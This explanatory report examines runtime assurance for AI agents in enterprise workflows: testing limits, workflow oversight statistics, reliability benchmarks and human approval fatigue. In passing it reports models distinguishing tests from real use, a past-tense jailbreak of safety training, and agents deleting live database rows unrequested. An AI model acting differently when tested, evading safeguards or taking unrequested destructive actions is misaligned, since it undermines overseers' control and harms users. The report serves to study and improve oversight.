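# Runtime assurance for AI-driven enterprise workflows

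## AI decisions in business workflows and what assuring them means

A workflow is a repeatable business process with defined steps, such as settling an insurance claim or paying an invoice. Organisations now let AI systems make some of the decisions in workflows, such as whether a claim is valid, whether an employee should get access to a database, or whether a program change is safe to install. Runtime assurance is the evidence and controls that keep such a system within acceptable limits while it operates. It supplements any testing the system's owner did beforehand. The term comes from flight control, where a complex controller that engineers cannot fully verify flies the aircraft while a monitor compares the aircraft's state with safe limits. When the aircraft nears a limit, the monitor switches control to a simpler backup that the engineers have verified.

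Software has acted without human approval for decades. Banks' computers, for example, refuse card payments using rules that programmers wrote in advance. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that produce text in reply, are newer. In their first business uses, a person read the reply. A claims handler might ask for a summary and a recommendation, read both, and decide. The handler was therefore a check on the model, even if nobody had planned it. When the same output goes straight to a payment system, that check is lost unless someone builds another.

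AI agents now do much of this work. An AI agent is a language model that plans, uses software tools and acts over several steps towards a goal. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an agent filing receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and vendor, chooses a category and submits the expense. If the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may stop and ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy before trying again. Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model, the "harness" of instructions and limits around it, the tools it can use, and the environment it runs in. Each part is a possible point of oversight. For instance, a company can add a rule to the harness that requires the user's confirmation before any expense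 is submitted, without changing the model.

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) discusses why an agent needs different checks from ordinary software. Ordinary programs have bugs, but explicit code largely limits what they normally do. An agent has a much wider range of possible actions, which shifts with context, and the rare ones can include unsafe use of a tool or disclosure of private data. An auditor can read a refund rule and know which refunds it permits, but nobody can read a language model that way, so the checks have to examine what the agent is about to do or has done.

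### One claim, from file to payment

In this example, which uses invented figures, an insurer's AI agent settles 10,000 small claims a day. A careful human check takes 6 minutes and costs $5 per claim. The agent gets 2% of its decisions wrong, and each error costs $200 on average, so the insurer loses $40,000 a day to 200 wrong decisions.

A customer's suitcase comes off a flight with a broken frame, and the customer claims under a travel insurance policy. First the agent extracts the date, the item and the amount from a form, a photo and a receipt. Then it retrieves the policy that was in force on that date. Next it judges whether the exclusion for wear and tear applies and how much is due after the deductible. Finally it either pays the claim by sending an instruction to the payment system or refuses it by sending the customer a letter.

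Nothing outside the insurer's computers changes until that last step, but an earlier mistake can affect every step after it. If the agent misreads the date, it may retrieve an expired policy, reason about it correctly and refuse a valid claim. Checks can be run at every step, and at three different times.

| Step | Before deployment | Before the action | After the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file | Run old claims with known contents | Compare the extracted amount with the receipt | Re-read a sample of settled files |
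| Retrieve the policy | Try expired and amended policies | Confirm that the policy covers the date of loss | Match settled claims against policy records |
| Judge the claim | Compare decisions with those of experienced handlers | Send doubtful claims to a person | Have handlers decide a sample again |
| Pay or refuse | Rehearse on a copy of the payment system | Block duplicates and sums above the policy limit | Follow appeals, complaints and returned payments |

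Only a check before the agent acts can spare this customer a wrong refusal, but it adds cost or delay to every claim checked, including the 98% that were already right. Checks after the action can use information that nobody had at the time, such as a better photograph submitted on appeal. These later checks work better for overpayments than for wrong refusals. An insurer that overpays still has a record of the payment and can try to recover the money, but a customer who is wrongly refused may give up without filing the appeal that would have revealed the mistake.

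Insurers put the human check in different places, even within one company. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of German pet-insurance claims were processed fully automatically in 2025, and that simple claims were paid within a few hours. In the company's Project Nemo, seven AI agents handle the steps of a simple claim from the coverage check to fraud detection, but a person makes the final payout decision, according to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*. Project Nemo still cut processing time from days to hours, so a human decision at the end does not by itself cancel the gain in speed.

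### Testing, review, monitoring and assurance

People in the field use these four words loosely, and some use them interchangeably. They answer different questions.

Pre-deployment testing is all the testing done before a system handles real cases. With it, the insurer might find that the agent decided 2% of last year's claims wrongly. That error rate applies to future claims only to the extent that they resemble last year's.

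In a review, a person or a machine checks an individual decision. Per-decision review covers every decision before it takes effect. Sampled review covers a chosen fraction, usually afterwards, to estimate the quality of the rest. The insurer learns through review that the suitcase claim in particular was decided wrongly.

Monitoring continuously measures the running system, tracking how many claims arrive, what share the agent refuses, and how long each one takes. It can show that refusals of luggage claims have doubled since Tuesday, but not which refusals were wrong. It can also miss a constant error rate, because an agent that makes 200 mistakes every day produces a flat line on every chart, which looks healthy. Somebody has to review actual decisions to find those mistakes.

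Assurance is justified confidence that a system stays within set limits, together with the means to act when it does not. Testing, review and monitoring all contribute to it. At the insurer, assurance would require a manager who has set a tolerable rate of wrong decisions, receives evidence about the actual rate, and can take luggage claims away from the agent that same afternoon.

*AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, uses "assurance" more broadly, to mean a whole strategy for evaluating AI systems before and after release. It argues that testing an AI system reduces risk but cannot certify correctness. The same evaluation of the same system can return different scores on different days, and a supplier may update a model without telling the companies that depend on it. The paper therefore treats a single evaluation before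 launch as weak evidence and argues that evaluation must continue for as long as the system runs. It reports no experiment, but both problems are real enough to matter to anyone who uses a supplier's model.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides harder evidence that a system's surroundings change after launch. It analysed how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default requires users to approve each action. Newer users switched to automatic approval of everything in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for new users, so they had changed how they supervised it rather than simply stopped. No test before release could have measured either shift. A company that relies on human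 approval as a control should expect the way people carry it out to change.

### How workflows connect AI output to action

In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) examined how often anything intervenes between a model's output and its consequences. They studied workflows from n8n, an open-source platform where users automate a process by drawing it as a graph. Each node is one operation, such as querying a database or sending an email. Users share their designs as public templates, which are files that list the nodes, their settings and their connections. Tang and colleagues kept the templates that contained a language-model component and removed duplicates, near-duplicates and fragments with no meaningful logic, which left 6,003 workflows.

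From every model node, a program then followed the connections downstream for up to six steps, looking for a node that acts on an outside service. It sorted the workflows by what lay along the way:

- In 2.78% of workflows (167 of them), at least one path ran through a human approval step. Tang and colleagues call this human-mediated coupling.
- In 41.80%, no path had an approval step, but at least one ran through workflow logic such as a branch, a parser or a validation rule.
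- In 26.52%, the model's output reached the action directly.
- In 22.71%, the program found no path from the model to an outside action, and in the last 6.20% it found no model node that it could trace.

Logic-mediated and direct coupling together make up 68.32%. Of the workflows in which the model's output reaches an action, about 3.9% have a human approval step.

These categories can overstate or understate the oversight in a workflow. A workflow counted as human-mediated if it had one approval step anywhere, even if the model could take a different action by another route without approval. Nodes that choose between Slack and email counted as logic alongside nodes that verify an amount, so the 41.80% labelled "logic-mediated" is an upper limit on the share with a genuine automated check. The method could also miss human oversight, because the program recognised only explicit signs of approval,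 such as the phrase "wait for approval", and could not detect approval outside the workflow. For example, one template that Tang and colleagues describe sorts incoming Gmail messages and saves suggested replies as drafts. A person still has to send them, but no node in the file represents that step.

Another of their examples, a template for tracking invoices, is similar to the insurer's problem. A user uploads an invoice through Slack, software converts the image to text, and a Claude model extracts the amount, the vendor and other fields. Ordinary code then fixes the format of the output, looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with existing database records. Ambiguous cases go to a person, who can approve the invoice as paid, approve it as unpaid or archive it. This division of labour is sensible, but none of the automatic checks compares the extracted fields with the original document.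 If the model extracts a plausible but wrong amount from a new invoice, the format is valid and no duplicate turns up, so the error may pass every check.

Only 1,829 of the 6,003 workflows used any of the platform's error-handling features, and Tang and colleagues could trace that handling back to a model's output in just 684 of them. Most of it consisted of settings to retry a failed step or continue regardless, which help when a step crashes but not when a model runs normally and returns the wrong answer.

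A template file shows a workflow's design but omits much of what matters for assurance, including whether anyone runs the workflow, what the model produced, and whether a safety branch ever ran. Public templates also lean towards tutorials and demonstrations, while companies keep most production workflows private. Tang and colleagues checked 200 workflows by hand and confirmed that the program had traced their paths correctly, which supports the classification but does not make the sample representative. The 2.78% is therefore good evidence about the designs that people publish and copy, but poor evidence about the share of business decisions that take effect without human approval.

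*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who build AI agents and interviews with 20 teams, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results are based on 86 systems in production or pilot use. Among the 60 systems with answers to the relevant question, 68% ran at most 10 steps before human intervention, and 47% ran four or fewer. These systems may be closely supervised, but the survey question was about how many steps can run until "user input is required", not whether a person reviews the agent's decisions. The suitcase claim takes four steps, so an agent that must stop for input after four could pay the claim before stopping.

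In interviews, Pan and colleagues found that people often make the final check in production: the agent suggests an action and an expert approves it. One team's agent helps clinical staff obtain insurance approval for treatment. It looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, always in that order. Its mistakes become apparent only later, through consequences such as financial losses or late approvals for patients. Respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' own professional networks, and Pan and colleagues advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

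Usage data provide a third view and seem more reassuring. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) made through its public service, Anthropic estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% had a human involved in some way, and 0.8% were irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where a programmer is often at the keyboard. These figures do not contradict the n8n count, because a person who gives an agent instructions counts as involved even without approving any particular action.

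The figure for irreversible actions is a share of all calls, so it can be small even if every case ends in an irreversible call. For example, settling one claim may take a dozen calls that only read files and look up policies, followed by a single call that pays the claim.

The insurer's agent makes 10,000 such decisions a day, and people would need 1,000 hours a day to check them all. Which decisions need a check before they take effect, and what evidence would justify skipping that check for the others?

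## What testing before deployment can and cannot show

Testing before launch is the natural place to look for that evidence, because the insurer can find and repair faults before any customer's money depends on the system. Badagi and colleagues argue that such testing reduces risk but cannot certify a system, that is, establish in advance that its error rate will stay below a stated limit. The full case for that view has four premises: there are never enough tests to rule out rare errors, test cases differ from live ones, later changes make old results out of date, and small errors multiply over many steps. All four are partly right, and how much they matter depends on the workflow.

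### Counting clean tests

Suppose that the agent gets each claim wrong with probability p, and that the test claims are independent random draws from the claims it will handle later. The chance of n correct decisions in a row is then (1 − p)^n. A poor agent could still pass by luck, so the tester can rule out only error rates that would make a clean run very unlikely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives the error rate at which a clean run would happen one time in 20. A clean run is even less likely at higher rates, so after n correct decisions the tester can rule those rates out with 95% confidence.

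Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Someone also has to establish the right answer to each test claim. The table's figures for this work are the insurer's 6 minutes and $5 per claim.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Hours of checking | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 15 | $745 |
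| 0.1% | 2,995 | 300 | $15,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3,000 | $150,000 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 30,000 | $1.5 million |

An agent that errs on 2% of claims will rarely get even 149 in a row right, so the insurer would estimate the error rate instead. If it tests 1,000 claims for $5,000 and finds 20 wrong decisions, it has a useful estimate, with a 95% interval from about 1.2% to 3.1%, or 120 to 310 wrong decisions a day.

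A single error during testing raises the number of tests needed to rule out a 0.1% error rate from about 3,000 to about 4,700. If engineers respond by rewriting the agent's instructions, they must start the count again from zero, because the earlier results belong to a different system. An overall error rate can also hide a much higher rate in one category. If 1% of claims involve a handwritten foreign receipt, a test of 3,000 claims will include about 30 of them. Even if the agent handles all 30 correctly, its error rate on such claims could plausibly be as high as 9.5%.

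*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) is the classic statement of the problem. It considers flight controllers and similar software, for which designers typically demand a failure probability between one in 10 million and one in a billion over a mission of one to ten hours. One in a billion over ten hours implies an average of 10 billion hours between failures. One copy of the system running around the clock would take 1.14 million years, on average, to fail once, and 10,000 copies running together would still take 114 years. Butler and Finelli, both NASA engineers, also extrapolated from the rate at which programmers had removed bugs from six experimental programs. Finding the last bug that mattered would alone have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

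This extreme form of the argument does not apply to most business decisions. A flight controller may process ten inputs a second, and one failure can destroy the aircraft, so the tolerable failure rate is about three per million billion inputs. A wrong claim costs the insurer $200, and an error rate of 0.1% would be excellent. Butler and Finelli accepted that experiments can measure "low reliability" systems, which they defined as those that fail more than once in 1,000 hours. The insurer's agent fails about eight times an hour, so it falls within that category. Butler and Finelli also calculated that a system taking one input a month would need only 16 days of testing to meet the one-in-a-billion standard, if each test took a tenth of a second. However, they warned that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. For an insurer, this checking is the main expense of testing.

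The argument is stronger for errors that are rare and very large. Suppose the agent might misplace a decimal point and pay $1 million instead of $1,000, and the insurer will tolerate this once in 10 million claims. The insurer would need 30 million tests without this error, or more than eight years of claims. It could guard against the error far more cheaply with a payment limit in ordinary code.

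Butler and Finelli argued that building several versions and letting them vote doesn't solve the problem either, because nobody can verify that the versions fail independently. If three versions did fail independently, each once in a million inputs, at least two would fail together about three times in a trillion inputs. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Two language models that learned from much the same text could easily fail on the same inputs too.

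### Test cases and live cases

The 3/n rule applies when the test claims are a random sample of future claims, but the insurer has only past ones. Last year's files reflect that year's storms, policy wordings and frauds, which may differ from those in future claims.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" between how AI systems perform in tests and how they perform in the world, and gives several reasons for it. Many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. For example, a model may reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut. Good scores also do not reliably predict behaviour in use. In one study cited in the report, researchers trained language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to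 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Testers also cannot anticipate every way a system might fail. Researchers have bypassed safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. The report adds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes safety testing before release harder.

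Most of this evidence concerns general-purpose models, which people use in ways that testers did not anticipate. An insurer's claims agent has one job, and the insurer holds the claims files. The insurer can narrow the gap between testing and deployment with a shadow run, in which the agent decides live claims alongside the handlers but its decisions have no effect. The agent is then tested on current claims in the proportions in which they arrive, with few clues that it is in a test. A shadow run still cannot reproduce the effects of the agent's decisions. For example, customers may submit more small claims once they discover that the agent pays them without a receipt.

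*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tries to bring benchmarks closer to real work by using 94 tasks collected from seven companies that use or work with AI agents. The tasks include screening job applicants, optimising purchases and analysing medical insurance policies, and they keep the original vague instructions and scattered documents. The researchers tested 14 combinations of six models and four commercial agent products. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100 (95% interval 62.58 to 66.24, from three complete runs). Scores varied widely by type of work. Two combinations reached 88.09 in procurement, but none exceeded 38.91 in human resources.

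Many tasks gave partial credit, so a score of 64.41 does not mean that the agent completed 64% of them. Low scores can also reflect a debatable answer key. In one task, the agent chose six of 24 applicants for an internship, and the researchers compared its choice with the company's actual interview decisions. If the company also interviewed six, choosing at random would score 25 on average. An agent that chose differently from the company did not necessarily choose worse applicants. The insurer has the same problem when it marks the agent against handlers' old decisions, some of which were wrong.

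*AlphaEval* appeared in April 2026, and the models it tested, which also include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, are no longer the strongest. The score of 64.41 therefore reflects early 2026 and is not an upper limit for current models. The finding that standards change may stay relevant for longer. Several of the companies raised their requirements during the project as they saw what agents could do.

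*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) argues from the example of self-driving cars that evidence supports a claim only for the conditions and amount of use it covers. One analysis it discusses covers 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver, but severe crashes are so rare that demonstrating a difference in their rate takes hundreds of millions of miles. The results also apply only to roads and weather like those in the data. Likewise, an insurer that has tested its agent on luggage claims has learned little about how it would handle medical ones.

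### Changes after the test

A test result describes one combination of model, instructions, tools and data. Companies change all of these, and sometimes their suppliers make the change. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, lost a model this way when Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected its users to Gemini 3.6 Flash before the evaluation began.

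Their study also shows how much a model's reliability can depend on its reasoning effort setting. Higher effort lets the model produce more intermediate text before answering. They tested models on 544 questions that people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture, arranged in families of four close variants. From six attempts at each question, they calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did so for 80.5% of families at high effort and 63.1% at low effort. On mathematical and symbolic tasks, its score fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. A company that lowers the setting after testing to save money would be relying on tests of what is in effect a different system.

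A model's score also depends on the software it runs in. In *AlphaEval*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 11 points lower in OpenAI's Codex than in Claude Code, while GPT-5.2 scored 15 points lower in Claude Code than in GitHub Copilot. Changing data can also lower scores. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet scored a perfect 1.0 on tasks that involved removing duplicates and retrying failed requests. When the contents of the web pages changed between visits, they missed a third of the records they should have collected, and their scores fell to 0.80. A newer model, Claude Fable 5, still scored 1.0.

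Some changes give no warning. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a system that looked up customer profiles before deciding whether to approve requests. When the profile service began to time out, the system used old or incomplete copies of the profiles that had the right format. Wrong approvals rose for one group of requests, but the logs showed no failures. This is one engineer's account, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

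The usual answer is to repeat the tests after every change and to contract with suppliers for fixed model versions where possible. This works for changes the company knows about, provided its tests are useful. In a survey of 27 AI product companies, Lu and colleagues found that 63% had little confidence that they could tell whether a model update improved their product. A quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria, and 70% left testing to developers as a side task. Companies can detect unannounced changes, including changes in the claims themselves, only through measurement during operation.

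### Running the same case again

An unchanged language model may also handle the same case differently on two occasions, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. This is partly because rounding in its arithmetic depends on how busy the servers are. One correct decision in a test is therefore weak evidence that the agent would decide the same claim correctly again.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this variation along with other properties that an average score conceals. They took four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power:

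- Consistency is how far repeated runs of a task give the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources.
- Robustness is how well performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or a user rephrases the request.
- Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures.
- Safety, in their narrow sense, is how rarely the agent breaks operating rules and how little harm results when it does.

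Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tests came from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and τ-bench simulates airline customers who want bookings changed or refunded. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the instructions, altered data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

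The outcome consistency score for each task is (2s − 1)², where s is the share of successful runs. A task with five successes in five runs scores 1, one with four scores 0.36, and one with three scores 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the outcome is the same every time.

Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only a little on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcomes remained inconsistent. Most agents coped well with broken tools and altered formats, but some still had trouble when a request was reworded. Stated confidence moved closer to actual success rates, but on GAIA it became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The newest models broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds, a concern for insurers, remained the most common violation.

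The combined score deliberately excludes accuracy, so a flat line does not mean that new agents fail as often as old ones. The study also used only two benchmarks, built the agent only one way for each, and relied on a language model to judge rule violations. The study is good evidence that accuracy does not guarantee consistency, but weaker evidence about how reliable any particular business system is.

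Results from November 2026 show faster progress on simple tasks. On the families of questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 83.4% and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 49.7% and Fable 5.2 73.7%. These were single questions without tools, and Kelly and colleagues had selected them because earlier models got them wrong. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which is a concern for anyone whose agent reads photographs and receipts.

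Agents remain much less consistent on longer tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested each model five times per task on engineering tasks that experts wrote for unfamiliar codebases. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, but on all five runs for only 9. GPT-6 Astra earned it at least once on 36 tasks and on all five runs for 15. Opus 5.5 is the better choice if an engineer can check several attempts and keep the best, but GPT-6 Astra is preferable when the agent has only one attempt, as when it settles a claim.

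### Errors over many steps

If a task has 20 independent steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds 82% of the time (0.99^20). For the whole task to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed 99.95% of the time. The insurer's process has only four steps, so its overall error rate of 2% corresponds to one error in 200 at each step.

Real steps are not independent, as critics of this calculation point out, but how much this matters depends on what the 99% measures. If it is each step's success rate when all earlier steps have succeeded, multiplying the rates gives the exact overall rate, even if the steps are dependent. If it is each step's success rate across all cases, the overall rate can be anywhere from 80%, when every step fails on different cases, to 99%, when the same difficult 1% of cases fail at every step.

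In *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of single attempts correctly. If every attempt had carried the same independent risk, all 16 attempts at a family would have succeeded about 70% of the time. The measured figure was 92.4%, because nearly all the failures were clustered on a few questions that the model got wrong almost every time. Failures on different variants within a family, by contrast, were close to independent. The steps of a workflow are also different tasks, so an insurer should not assume that the clustering seen in repeated attempts will make a long process more likely to succeed.

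Correction helps more. If the agent or a check corrects 80% of errors before the next step, the effective error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and all 20 steps succeed 96% of the time. Results from Rabanser and colleagues suggest that agents already recover well from visible failures, such as a tool returning an error message. A plausible wrong result is harder to catch because nothing prompts the agent to recheck it.

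Pandey describes a case in which the first step of a process matched a client's details to the wrong record, a near-duplicate of the right one. The next steps fetched that record's profile and applied the correct risk rules to it. Every step passed its own checks, and the final output was coherent but wrong. Nobody noticed for several days. *AlphaEval* describes a similar failure in clinical trial planning, where an agent that gets the first day of treatment wrong miscalculates every later visit. End-to-end tests can find these errors, but testing each step separately will miss many of them.

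Newer models make fewer errors per step, which matters a great deal over a long process. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, rightly notes that rising benchmark scores do not prove that compounding failures have gone away, and that these failures do not show a lack of progress.

### What testing does well

Testing is still worthwhile because rejecting a bad system takes far fewer cases than certifying a good one. An agent that gets 10% of claims wrong has only a 0.5% chance of passing 50 tests in a row, so $250 of checking will almost certainly expose it. The insurer should set the pass mark before it sees any scores, so that the scores cannot influence it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this, along with repeated runs and a separate minimum for each measure, so that a high average cannot offset a serious weakness.

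Repeating the same tests after a change is also a good way to catch large regressions, where something that used to work no longer does. If an update doubles the error rate from 2% to 4%, a test of 1,000 claims on each version will usually reveal it, with about 20 errors before and 40 after. Reliably detecting a rise from 2% to 2.2% would take about 80,000 claims for each version, though running both versions on the same claims can reduce that number. An undetected rise of that size would cost the insurer $4,000 a day.

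Some parts of a workflow have so few possible inputs that engineers can test them all. If the insurer has 40 products and 12 reasons for refusal, ordinary code that selects the right letter has 480 cases to handle. Once all 480 pass, engineers need no statistical argument about untested cases, as long as the code and the rules stay the same. This is a good reason to move such choices out of the language model, whose inputs include any text or photograph a customer might send.

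A company can also use testing to set limits on what the agent handles. Suppose the insurer tests the agent on 4,000 claims and finds 80 wrong decisions, the same 2% error rate as before. Of these errors, 20 come from 3,000 claims with printed receipts (0.67%) and 60 come from 1,000 claims with handwritten ones (6%). If live claims arrive in the same proportions, the insurer could let the agent settle the 7,500 printed-receipt claims a day and send the other 2,500 to people. The agent's errors would then cost about $10,000 a day and the human checks $12,500. The total, about $22,500, is well below the original $40,000, provided that the handlers correct every mistake they see.

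The insurer should confirm the division on fresh claims, because anyone who searches enough categories will find one that looks safe by chance. It should also confirm any rule for releasing decisions by confidence score on fresh expert-labelled cases. Shared standards for such testing are recent. The UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that a network of government institutes completed its first guidance on evaluating AI in July 2026, and that its members are still discussing how to test agents.

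## Human review of every decision

Testing does not remove every error, so the insurer might have a person check every claim before the agent pays or refuses it. Many of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed already work this way. Such review depends on having enough people to handle the volume and on their noticing the errors.

### Enough hours

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the first condition as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of decisions that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each one needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available at that depth. For the insurer, V × L is 10,000 claims a day at 6 minutes each, or 1,000 hours a day. If each reviewer spends seven hours a day reviewing, the insurer needs about 143 reviewers.

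With only 50 reviewers, C is 350 hours and the ratio C/(VL) is 35%. The insurer can either review 3,500 claims for the full 6 minutes each and release the rest unchecked, or spend 2.1 minutes on every claim.

Hiring the other 93 people would satisfy the inequality but lose money. Full review costs $50,000 a day and the errors cost $40,000, so the insurer would be $10,000 a day worse off even if reviewers caught every error. A check pays for itself when p × d × (cost of an error) exceeds the cost of the check, where p is the error rate and d is the share of errors that reviewers catch. At $5 a check and $200 an error, p × d must exceed 2.5%, which is impossible because the agent's p is only 2%. But if the agent gets 6% of claims with handwritten receipts wrong, as in the earlier test, the expected loss is $12 a claim, so review of those claims pays if handlers catch more than 42% of the errors.

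Volume may also grow. Naito models the load V × L as growing at a compound rate g each year, while capacity starts at s times the initial load and rises by a fixed fraction a of its starting level each year. Overload begins when (1 + g)^t = s(1 + at). Compound growth always overtakes linear growth, so hiring at a steady pace only postpones overload. If the load grows by 30% a year and the organisation hires nobody new, doubling the initial staff delays overload by 2.6 years.

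The load can take a long time to overtake the reviewers, though. Suppose the insurer starts with 200 reviewers, so s is 1.4, and adds 20 a year. If claims grow by 30% a year, the load overtakes the reviewers in about two years. If claims grow by 5% a year, it takes about 40. If the staff grows by the same percentage as the claims, because premiums pay for both, the load never overtakes them.

Naito limits the argument to fields where anyone can submit work, such as patent examination, court filings and peer review. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 2.7 times as many applications as in the month before, which the trade press linked to AI drafting. The argument does not cover a hospital with a fixed medical staff, because the hospital controls its own caseload. An insurer is closer to the hospital, since the number of policies limits the number of claims, although quick automatic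 payment could encourage customers to claim for smaller losses. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, and each organisation would have to measure the growth rates for itself.

Hiring reviewers is therefore still the right choice when volume is steady, errors are expensive and they are good at finding them. If each wrong claim cost $2,000 instead of $200, the agent's errors would cost $400,000 a day, and $50,000 of review would pay for itself by catching just over one error in eight.

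L can also rise or fall. An AI draft may take more time to check than it saves in writing. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports on a Dartmouth study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors. In the study, AI replies were often too long and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details that a doctor would have to remove. The study compared the drafts with what doctors would write, so it is indirect evidence about working time.

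Better tools can shorten a review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for checking debt cases in which a court may rule against a defendant who never responded. Reviewers with the tool spent over 25% less time on each legal requirement, and their accuracy rose by 6.0%. A 25% saving would cut the insurer's check to 4.5 minutes and its staff to about 107 people, which is still a large department for checking an agent that is usually right.

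### What reviewers notice

Approval fatigue is the loss of scrutiny that comes from approving one request after another. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both call it a core weakness of human approval.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a company post from August, reports an experiment on how much people miss when reviewing permission requests. A research vendor gave programming work to 1,053 paid professional testers in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Claude Code asked for their permission as it worked, and partway through each session one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

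The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. An automated classifier, a program that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%, and the other 110 got past both. Having the testers review what the classifier allowed would therefore have changed very little.

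Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session caught it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than track one person's attention over time, and differences between testers with long and short sessions could account for some of the gap. Even testers who had seen few prompts missed about five dangerous commands in six, so fatigue cannot explain most of the misses, and regular breaks would not have fixed this kind of review.

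The test's setting limits how far its result generalizes. Testers may have been careless because their own files were not at risk, but they may also have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. They were reading shell commands, which are terse technical instructions to a computer, whereas a claims handler reads a receipt and a policy in a familiar field and encounters an error in about one of every 50 claims. Anthropic was also testing its own product. It made the automated check the default on several of its plans that month, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

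Anthropic's data from real use suggest the same, though less conclusively. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that rate alone is weak evidence, because even a perfect reviewer of the insurer's agent would approve 98% of claims. The stronger evidence is how often users avoid the prompts. At some point, 62% had switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

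Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated checks.

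These are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not measure the risk of an ordinary session. If the safety systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones, for example, serious flagged harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all automated ones, which reverses the order. Users also chose their own mode, so anyone who followed Anthropic's advice and kept manual approval for risky work would have raised the manual figure without being a worse reviewer. The experiment is much better evidence than this comparison because it had the people and the classifier review the same commands.

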